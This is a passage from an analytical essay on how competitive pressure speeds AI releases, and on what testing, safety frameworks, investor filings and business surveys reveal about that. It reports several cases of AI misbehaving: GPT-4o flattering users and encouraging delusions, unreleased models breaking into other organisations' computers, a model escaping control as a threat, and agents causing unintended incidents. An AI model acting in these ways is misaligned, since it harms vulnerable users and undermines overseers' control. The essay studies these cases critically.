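| GPT-4o's encouragement of delusions | Often only relatives | About 5 months after the first emails | Illness and, families allege, deaths |
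| Grok's sexualised pictures | The person pictured, on finding out | About 2 weeks | Copies of the pictures |
| Character.AI's conversations with children | Parents, if they saw them | More than 3 years | Deaths and injuries that families blame on it |

People whom Bing insulted could post screenshots the same day. But a chatbot user who is sinking into a delusion thinks the conversation is going well and may press the thumbs-up button. Many of the women in Grok's pictures didn't use Grok, so a survey of its users would have missed them.

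Detecting rare harms also requires a large trial. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If an update raised such a rate to 0.10%, a trial of 10,000 users would include about ten cases instead of seven, which could easily be chance. A trial of a million would include 1,000 instead of 700, too large a difference to be chance. A company that counted cases in the larger trial could therefore detect the problem after 300 extra cases, whereas releasing the update to 500 million people would add 150,000. OpenAI went from a small trial to all users in two days and wasn't counting such cases.

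Feedback can also make a product worse. ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery both while OpenAI was training HH and during the trial. When GPT-5 flattered them less, they complained of losing a friend. By mid-October 2025, Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again, saying OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. A company can switch off a model in a day, but this gets harder once people are attached to it, and those people are often the ones it harms.

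Governments adapted to chatbots, but more slowly than the products changed. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged technology companies to guard against sycophantic and delusional answers. A month later, Kentucky sued Character.AI, becoming the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). GPT-4o had been gone from ChatGPT for eight months when the eight states sued OpenAI. Companies can also slow this adaptation. A parent who had sued Character.AI told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the company was fighting to keep the case out of public view.

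### Releases that nobody writes about

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and only the April one became famous. Reporters don't investigate updates that go well, and people whom ChatGPT talked out of a bad decision have no reason to sue. Some failures may also never become public, because they happen in software that businesses use privately. Like the older disasters, these four cases can't show how often early releases go wrong or whether later ones would have gone better.

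The evidence that rivals caused the hurry is also uneven. Nadella spoke openly of a race. The documented pressure at OpenAI in April 2025 was to raise daily use, which a company with no competitors might also want. For Grok, the evidence is mainly that xAI entered the market late. Before ChatGPT existed, when hardly anyone else was selling what he planned to sell, Shazeer already wanted to launch fast, so he might well have chosen the same date without any rivals.

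## Company documents, staff accounts and outside testers

To learn why a company chose a release date, outsiders mostly have to rely on what its own people disclose. Staff who talk to reporters are often unhappy with their employer, and former staff may have made a career of criticising it. Companies want to sell shares when they write for investors and to look responsible when they write for regulators. All these accounts are most believable where opponents agree, or where somebody admits a fact that hurts their own case.

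### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check the safety of new models, sometimes less than a week. GPT-4's testers had six months, according to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes. It didn't name them, so readers can't tell how many had worked on both GPT-4 and the later models.

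OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and did not deny that testing had become shorter. Four days after the report, it published a new version of its rules for handling the most serious risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which makes a similar argument. OpenAI can now improve a model with less new training, so it releases models more often and wants tests that keep up. It runs automated tests on every model the rules cover. It adds slower studies, in which experts try to misuse the model or scientists run laboratory trials, only when an internal safety committee wants more evidence.

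The two sides agree that testing time fell, but disagree about whether a few days are enough. That may well be enough for a small update to a model the company already understands. But Anthropic's experience suggests that companies learn less from quick tests as models improve. In a post explaining its revised rules, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that a model is safe. Passing them doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies finished.

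Anthropic had also tried testing every three months. It found that its teams ran frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers said they were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers often share a single, capped connection to the model, so they can't make up for lost time by running more tests at once. Good tests have also become expensive. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder cybersecurity test, which would need unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

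These reports don't show that testing time kept falling, and it may have been just as short in 2025 as in 2026. The Financial Times compared six months with days at one company, while Axios compared weeks with days for outside testers across the industry.

Testers have a reason to ask for more time, since testing is their business, but they also depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side", and he thinks this is why they accept short testing periods and limited access. A tester who fears losing access would be more likely to keep quiet than to exaggerate, which makes the complaints more credible.

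In 2026, unreleased models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers, as Gioino recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Some testers therefore want to start during training, which would also give them more time than the gap between a finished model and its launch date.

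### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if one did.

The time is generous by the standards of 2025, but the access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised outside evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an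 approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

The rules on publication could matter more. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee says that a manager cut a test from three weeks to four days to meet a launch date. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and no document recorded it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined, but not what the employee had said. Assessors may therefore learn a lot about the models but be unable to report much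 about how the company weighs safety against speed.

OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to invite assessors in. It says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, and California sued it in the same week. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. This allegation may have made the company keener to show that it had nothing to hide.

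### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers the case in which another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" against the same kind of danger. It would first have to confirm the release and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

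The clause responds to the fear of missing out, since it applies only after a rival's release. It does not let OpenAI lower its safeguards in order to release first. If two companies both had this clause, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's, but both could still lower them a long way, to just above those of the least careful developer.

The reasoning behind the clause applies better to some dangers than others. If one company's model already helps anybody who asks to make a biological weapon, a second poorly safeguarded model adds fairly little danger, because a terrorist needs only one. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a new danger, whatever other companies have released. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out weaker safeguards in that case, but OpenAI would decide whether it did.

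These rules also leave out most of what can go wrong with an early release. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as a disaster that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The April 2025 version stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), and left persuasion to the company's other policies. Ten days later OpenAI finished releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. That flattery was well outside the framework, as was almost anything the insurance claims agent could do.

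Google DeepMind adopted its Frontier Safety Framework a few months after Anthropic published the first version of its own policy, and Anthropic describes the two as broadly similar. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warns that it might not adopt the safeguards unless other developers adopt similar ones. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's, which applies only if a rival has released something dangerous.

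Anthropic originally made the firmest promise of the three. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that from 2023 the company was committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its policy now separates the precautions Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list if other companies don't.

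Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each company would do better if all were careful, but no company can make that happen alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements without help. For example, a RAND report found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

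This is an unusually direct admission that rivals affect a company's safety rules, and Anthropic had little to gain from making it. But Anthropic also concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before anyone could see whether keeping it would cause the damage the company predicts.

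Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some now doubt that any lab's safety promises are worth much. Part of the argument is over whether the old promise always depended on what other companies did. A commenter on the online essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic's employees never described it that way. Anthropic's current policy supports this recollection, since it describes the earlier commitments as applying regardless of what other developers did.

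Anthropic has kept some narrower commitments that depend on where it stands relative to competitors. The commitments in the first two rows below apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
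| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless rival is close behind | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic therefore promises to delay in the situations where it has the least to lose by delaying. It makes no firm promise when a careless competitor is close, the situation the race models describe. Still, the second row could do some good, because it resembles the conditional pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that pacing works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

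It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep its own rival clause. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that its coming Astra model might have crossed the highest threshold for cyberattacks. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

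The practices have become stricter. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for a training run, an addition that a less careful competitor avoids.

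OpenAI has since proposed a different answer to careless rivals. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it wants all leading developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they cross each new threshold of capability, so that cautious companies don't suffer commercially. The rival clause would let OpenAI weaken its precautions when a competitor was careless, whereas the new proposal would require the competitor to improve its own. Whether or not the proposal is right, it serves OpenAI's interests, because a company that already pays for expensive safeguards would benefit if everyone else had to buy them.

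### What Anthropic told investors

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter reported in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

The 80% figure measures how quickly customers move to a new model, so it doesn't show that a six-month delay would cost Anthropic 80% of its revenue. When Anthropic releases a better model, existing customers switch to it, but many would have kept paying for the old one if nothing better had been available.

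The cost of delay can instead be estimated roughly from revenue growth. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which is about 13% a month. If new models caused all of that growth, and releasing each one a month later had only delayed the growth by a month, the quarter's revenue would have been about 12%, or $2 billion, lower. The real cost would be smaller if some of the growth had other causes, and larger if customers left for a rival and didn't return.

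Anthropic has also signed contracts that depend on this growth continuing. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. In September Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20%, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July.

Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors that don't adopt similar ones. It gives the example of having delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month to protect its models better against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is some evidence that a frontier lab will give up time for security. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait, since a thief could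 have sold or copied the model, so the example is weaker evidence of how long it would wait to protect the public.

Shareholders will have little power to hurry Anthropic by voting. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can generally choose a majority of the board. By law, the directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Investors can still press for speed because Anthropic needs their money for computing power, and a falling share price would make that money more expensive to raise.

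David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety could fall behind. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes from it that Anthropic will not slow down in developing frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too.

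Both criticisms are consistent with the purpose of a prospectus, since the lawyers list every risk while the company tries to look like a sound investment. The company's statements about the past, such as the month's delay and the revenue from recent models, are stronger evidence than its warnings, because a false statement of fact would expose it to lawsuits.

### Researchers who resigned or lost their jobs

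Several safety researchers have left OpenAI because they thought it was moving too fast. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor whose staff shared his worries.

Daniel Kokotajlo left the same year over his own safety concerns. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. He therefore probably believes his criticisms, but he could still be wrong. He now runs the AI Futures Project, whose influence depends on people taking its warnings seriously. He also told Mills that he doesn't believe AI can be scaled up safely at all, a view that would make almost every release seem premature.

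AI companies still invite Kokotajlo to give talks to their employees, and he says those employees continually discuss whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". If he is right, many people building these models share some of the critics' doubts but have decided to carry on. Others in the industry disagree with him. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to scale AI safely. Palantir sells AI software, so it also has a stake in the answer.

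OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI denied punishing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job.

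Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who tells an outside tester about a problem may be helping the tester do its job while breaking a confidentiality rule. Outsiders cannot say who was right without knowing what the three disclosed and what OpenAI had authorised them to disclose. Five weeks later OpenAI signed METR as one of its four assessors, so it evidently had no objection to METR itself. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo includes a list of approved employees and a procedure for confirming what they say, which would settle in advance some of the questions this dispute left open.

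Companies can make it easier for staff to speak. Anthropic's policy promises that its agreements with current and former employees will not prevent them from raising safety concerns publicly, and that staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. But a formal right to speak may not be enough if staff have seen colleagues lose their jobs. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, future accounts of how OpenAI decides on releases will come mostly from former employees, who know less about its newest models.

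## Surveys of the businesses that adopt AI

Anthropic can rely so heavily on its newest models for revenue only because its customers adopt them quickly. Many of those customers are businesses, which may fear that a competitor will use AI before they do. Much of the evidence about this fear comes from surveys of executives by companies that also sell them AI services.

### Fear of falling behind

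IBM (2025) asked most directly about the fear of falling behind. With the research firm Oxford Economics, it surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. But only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. At least 27% therefore reported investing this way without agreeing that "fast and wrong" is better, which is consistent with feeling pressured to buy.

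The question was about "some technologies", not AI in particular, and the answers don't show whether respondents meant a cheap trial or a company-wide system. Buying a small pilot before knowing its value can be sensible, as *Pilot Early, Commit Late* argued.

The fear varied by country. IBM reported a share of 62% in the UK and Ireland, its *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments* reported 69% in India, and TechNode Global reported 77% in Singapore. Singapore's chief executives said that 23% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return, against 25% both in India and worldwide. This small gap gives little sign that fear led to bad purchases, though comparing so few averages is a weak test.

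IBM also has an interest in the answer, since it sells AI systems and consulting. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, encouraged the fear that the study measured when he wrote in the foreword that leaders who weren't using AI were "making a conscious business decision not to compete".

IBM surveyed another 2,000 chief executives in early 2026, mostly at large listed companies. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), which reports the results, gives no new figure for the fear of falling behind, so it can't show whether that fear has grown. In 2024 nearly half of chief executives expected advanced AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026, but only 10% now say it is. The gap may be partly due to a change in definition, because "advanced AI" meant generative AI in 2024 and agents in 2026. Chief executives have not become more cautious, however, as 72% expect agents to be mainly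 driving growth by 2030.

The consultancy BCG surveyed 2,360 executives in 2026, including 640 chief executives. *The Second Mover Advantage* (Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner, 2026) reports that 94% of organisations will keep investing even if AI doesn't pay off that year, and that half of the chief executives think their own job depends on getting AI right. A chief executive who thinks this might rather fail expensively along with every competitor than be the only one who waited. But organisations that expect AI to pay off later would also keep investing through a year without profit.

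### How prepared the buyers are

Technology chiefs, who have to make the AI systems their companies buy work, report more trouble. IBM (2026), again with Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 of them between January and April 2026. While 80% said their chief executive had ordered a transformation using AI, only 11% felt completely ready for the number of AI agents they expected to deploy within a year. At 77% of the organisations, adoption was already outpacing the rules and oversight meant to govern it.

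IBM's announcement doesn't show whether orders from the top cause poor preparation, because it gives only totals, not which firms gave which answers. The totals would be the same if every firm that felt ready was among the 20% without such an order, in which case 55% of that group felt ready, or if every one of them had an order, in which case 14% of firms with an order felt ready.

The technology chiefs also reported an average of 54 incidents a year in which an agent did something unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. About nine of the 54 took more than four hours to contain, and roughly three of those nine exposed data or breached security. We can't tell whether 54 is a lot without knowing how many tasks the agents completed.

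IBM says that organisations which build controls into their AI systems run 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual oversight, and have 25% fewer incidents. If those figures are taken literally, each of their agents would cause about a twentieth as many incidents. Good controls may explain some of the difference, but firms that run many agents may also give them simpler work.

Small businesses often use AI without a formal policy. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it, and 77% of all respondents wanted more training and resources. Owners who have taken a business course are probably better organised than most, so the share without a policy may be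 higher among small businesses generally. But a firm with four employees may not need a written policy.

Employers and workers give different accounts of training. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 95% of small businesses using AI were working to improve their employees' skills, and 47% were training them on the job, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). But when the Chamber's foundation and the pollster Ipsos surveyed workers at small businesses, only about one in ten said they had been offered formal AI training, as MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports. Both results could be accurate, because half of those workers didn't use AI and an owner may count any informal help as training. The workers' answers are probably a better guide to how prepared businesses are, since few owners would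 want to say they were doing nothing.

### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau, which does not sell AI, asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. It surveys about 1.2 million businesses, each once every 12 weeks. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26, when roughly one business in ten replied. They found that 18% of firms used AI. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because the largest firms use AI more. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

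The share of businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In April, firms' plans implied that about 22% would be using it by the autumn. By 1 December, 25% were, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis of the Census data cited in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Businesses therefore adopted AI slightly faster than they had planned. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that their plans for the first half of 2025 had also been accurate. These six-month plans have been much more accurate than the two-year predictions IBM collected from chief executives.

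In November 2025 Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that AI use, weighted by employment, had slipped to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". That month the Bureau broadened its question, which had previously covered only AI used in producing goods or services. Most of the difference between 11% and 32% therefore probably comes from the wording rather than from increased use.

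Surveys of executives and workers give higher figures than the Census. *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from February 2026, covers about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Its respondents were senior executives, mainly chief executives and finance chiefs, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of people at every level. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds a survey of individuals.

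| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026, via IBTimes UK | US businesses of all sizes | Any business function, past two weeks | 25% |
| Survey of individuals, November 2025, via Allen | People in the US | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| *Firm Data on AI*, winter 2025–26, via @IT | Executives of about 6,000 firms | Any AI technology | 69% (US: 78%) |
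| Goldman Sachs, August 2026, via The Tribune | 2,473 small-business owners | Use by the business | 86% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026, via Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |

More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, whereas most American businesses are small. Workers also use AI that their employer never formally adopted, which helps explain why the figure is higher for individuals than for firms. An executive who reads that 89% of organisations use AI may feel badly behind, although three quarters of American businesses had not used it in the previous two weeks.

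### Why more use has not brought more profit

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of AI-using organisations that were expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%. Only 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant. These are shares of people, not companies. More than a quarter of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs were middle managers or had no management role, so some of them may not know what affects their company's profit.

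*Firm Data on AI* found that 89% of executives saw no effect from AI on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. They expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, but 60% expected none at their own firm. In a March 2026 analysis, Goldman Sachs found that half of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American share index, had discussed AI. Among the larger companies of the S&P 500, 10% had quantified its effect in specific uses and 1% had quantified its effect on earnings, according to Fortune (2026).

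One explanation is that many firms bought AI before they knew what to do with it. Another is that a new technology costs money at first and raises profit only once people have reorganised their work around it. Suppose two insurers each spend $2 million on AI and save $500,000 in the first year. The first bought in a hurry, its staff barely use the system, and it keeps saving $500,000 a year. The second spends the first year retraining its staff and redesigning its appeals department, and then saves $1.5 million a year. After one year both are $1.5 million down, and both would tell McKinsey that AI had not raised profit. After three years the first is still $500,000 down and the second is $1.5 million up.

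New adopters could also hold the average down, because they have had no time to profit from AI. That can't explain much of McKinsey's result, since the share of organisations using AI rose only from 88% to 89%. The share expanding their use rose by six points, which matters more because expansion brings new costs.

A third possibility is that AI works but competition passes the gains to customers. If every insurer uses AI to handle appeals more cheaply and cuts its premiums to match, none of them earns more, but any insurer that refused to adopt it would lose business.

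The firms that profit most have usually changed how they work. Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's most successful group had fundamentally redesigned some work processes, compared with a quarter of the rest. The consultancy Accenture also found that changes in firms' processes lagged behind their use of AI, according to ITPro. These findings support the idea of a lag, but McKinsey's successful group contained only 92 people, and well-run companies may be better both at redesigning work and at making money. Good management might also explain Bonney and colleagues' finding that firms using AI more widely perform better. McElheran and colleagues (2025) point out that there is little broad evidence on whether AI causes such gains or how they change over time.

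A better test would follow the same firms for several years and record how well each had prepared before adopting AI. If the benefits simply take time to appear, firms that adopted in 2023 should by now be pulling ahead of those that adopted in 2025. If haste is the problem, badly prepared firms should stay behind however long they have had the technology. McKinsey has the beginnings of such a sample in the 552 people who answered its survey in both 2025 and 2026. It used their answers to check its comparisons between years, such as the finding that 32% of respondents had expected AI to shrink their workforce but only 14% later said it had.

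### Learning from early adopters

Levin and colleagues argue that companies that waited to adopt AI can now do better than those that adopted it first. Their claim is about buyers of AI, who gain differently from being early than sellers do. They estimate that the price of running a leading model fell from about $30 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in 2021 to under $2 in 2024 and $0.25 or less now. Getting a first generative AI system into regular use could once take a business 18 months or more, and now takes three to six.

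Levin and colleagues describe the reward from adopting AI as R × D − C, where R is how much of the possible benefit a firm obtains, D is how far that benefit still sets it apart from competitors, and C is the cost of entry. Early adopters had a high D but a low R and a high C. Firms that wait too long will have a high R and a low C, but D will be close to zero because everyone else will have the same tools. Levin and colleagues conclude that now is the best time to adopt AI in most industries.

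These curves are illustrations, not measurements, and the conclusion depends on how fast D falls. With invented figures, adopting early might have been worth 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.23, while adopting today is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.30. If D falls from 0.5 today to 0.1 in two years, adopting then is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.04, so the firm should hurry. If D falls only to 0.4, adopting then is worth 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.31, so the firm may as well wait.

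BCG earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so it gains more from advising them to act now than from advising them to wait another two years. Its evidence on urgency is mixed. BCG and Statista surveyed 555 senior people at European companies by telephone in April and May 2026, and 86% of the German executives expected firms that fail to expand AI within three years to fall permanently behind. Yet Levin and colleagues report that AI budgets had fallen since 2025, while in BCG's larger survey AI spending was on course to double as a share of revenue.

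Although prices have fallen, a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui, one of Tinkoff's co-authors, says the amount of text companies process has grown faster than the price of processing it has fallen.

A company that adopts AI later can avoid some expensive mistakes. Half of the chief executives in IBM's 2025 survey said rapid investment had left them with disconnected, piecemeal technology, a problem that a company starting today could plan for. It would learn more if early adopters published their failures, but they have little reason to help a competitor. An insurer choosing its first AI agent, for example, will probably hear about other insurers' results mainly from the companies trying to sell it one.

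## Slowing some work while speeding up the rest

A firm can release part of a product now and hold back the rest. Steps that expose more people to the product or make it more capable call for the most caution. The firm can delay these steps and put the time and staff into testing, safeguards and learning, so that the delay is shorter and the product is better at the end of it.

Suppose the claims agent drafts appeals well, but nobody knows how it behaves when it answers an insurer by itself. The firm could sell the drafting service now, with households checking and sending their own letters, and hold back the automatic replies. If the remaining tests need 24 engineer-months of work, four engineers would finish in six months, and moving four more over from new features might cut that to three. Meanwhile, the firm would have customers, income and a growing record of won and lost appeals.

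Extra staff can't shorten every test. If insurers take 60 days to decide an appeal, the firm has to wait 60 days to see the result.

Companies can also approach safety work the way a fast product team works. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature methods of managing AI risk could take decades if companies left the job to researchers. He would rather companies adopted rough commitments early and revised them as problems appeared, as they would with the first version of an app. He suggests that critics look less at how rigorous a company's rules are and more at how often it revises them. But the direction of the changes matters too, because a company that revises its rules freely can also weaken them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

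### Why skipping improvement looks like progress

Firms in a hurry often cut improvement work first. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why, using case studies of industrial companies and a simulation model. A team's output depends on the hours it spends producing and on its capability, which is how much its skills, tools and methods let it produce per hour. Capability declines unless people spend time on training, maintenance and better methods. A manager can raise output right away by moving hours from that work to production, but the damage appears only months later.

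Suppose a software team spends 80% of its time on new features and 20% on tests, repairs and tools, which is just enough to keep its capability steady at 1. Its output is then 0.8. If the team spends all its time on features, output rises to 1. But if capability then falls by 5% a month, the team produces less than before from the sixth month, and after a year its output is 0.54. Returning to the old routine then would lower output further, to 0.43, because a fifth of the team's time would go back to tests, repairs and tools, which would stop the decline in capability but not reverse it.

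Repenning and Sterman call this a capability trap. A team can escape only by accepting lower output for a while, which is hardest when it is already behind. Managers who see output falling also tend to blame staff for not working hard enough, so they press for more hours and leave even less time for repairs. The trap takes time to form, so a team that skips maintenance for two weeks before a launch and then catches up may lose very little.

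Anthropic seems to have had a backlog of this kind of work. By the end of November 2026 it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to the Russian magazine Profil. The figure doesn't show how many were serious.

Surveys by DORA, a Google research programme on how teams build software, suggest that AI tools bring both more speed and more failures. DORA measures throughput, which is how quickly and often a team delivers changes, and instability, which is how often those changes fail or need unplanned repairs. In its 2024 report, heavier AI use was associated with slightly lower throughput and more instability. In the 2025 report, which surveyed nearly 5,000 people, 90% of whom used AI at work, heavier use was associated with higher throughput but still more instability.

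The two effects multiply. If a team delivers 120 changes a month instead of 100, and 7% of them fail instead of 5%, its failures rise from 5 to 8.4, or by about two thirds. DORA's researchers looked at whether quick repairs make such failures matter less, and found no sign that AI use reduced the harm instability does to products and the people who build them.

DORA surveyed people about their own teams at a single point in time, so its results cannot show that AI caused the failures. A team with an impossible deadline might both use more AI and skip more tests. The finding of instability is more believable because Google sells AI coding tools and so has a reason to play it down. DORA interprets its results to mean that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, helping teams that test well and adding to the disorder in teams that don't.

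### Releasing in stages

Suppose an AI product has 5 million sessions a day, and a new version has a fault that harms one session in 10,000. A test of 3,000 sessions before release has only a 26% chance of including at least one harmful session (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). To reach 95%, the firm would need to test about 30,000 sessions, and its testers would still have to recognise the harm.

A staged release limits the harm at each step:

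| Share of sessions | Sessions a day | Harms a day | Harms in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 5 | 35 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 50 | 350 |
| 100% | 5 million | 500 | 3,500 |

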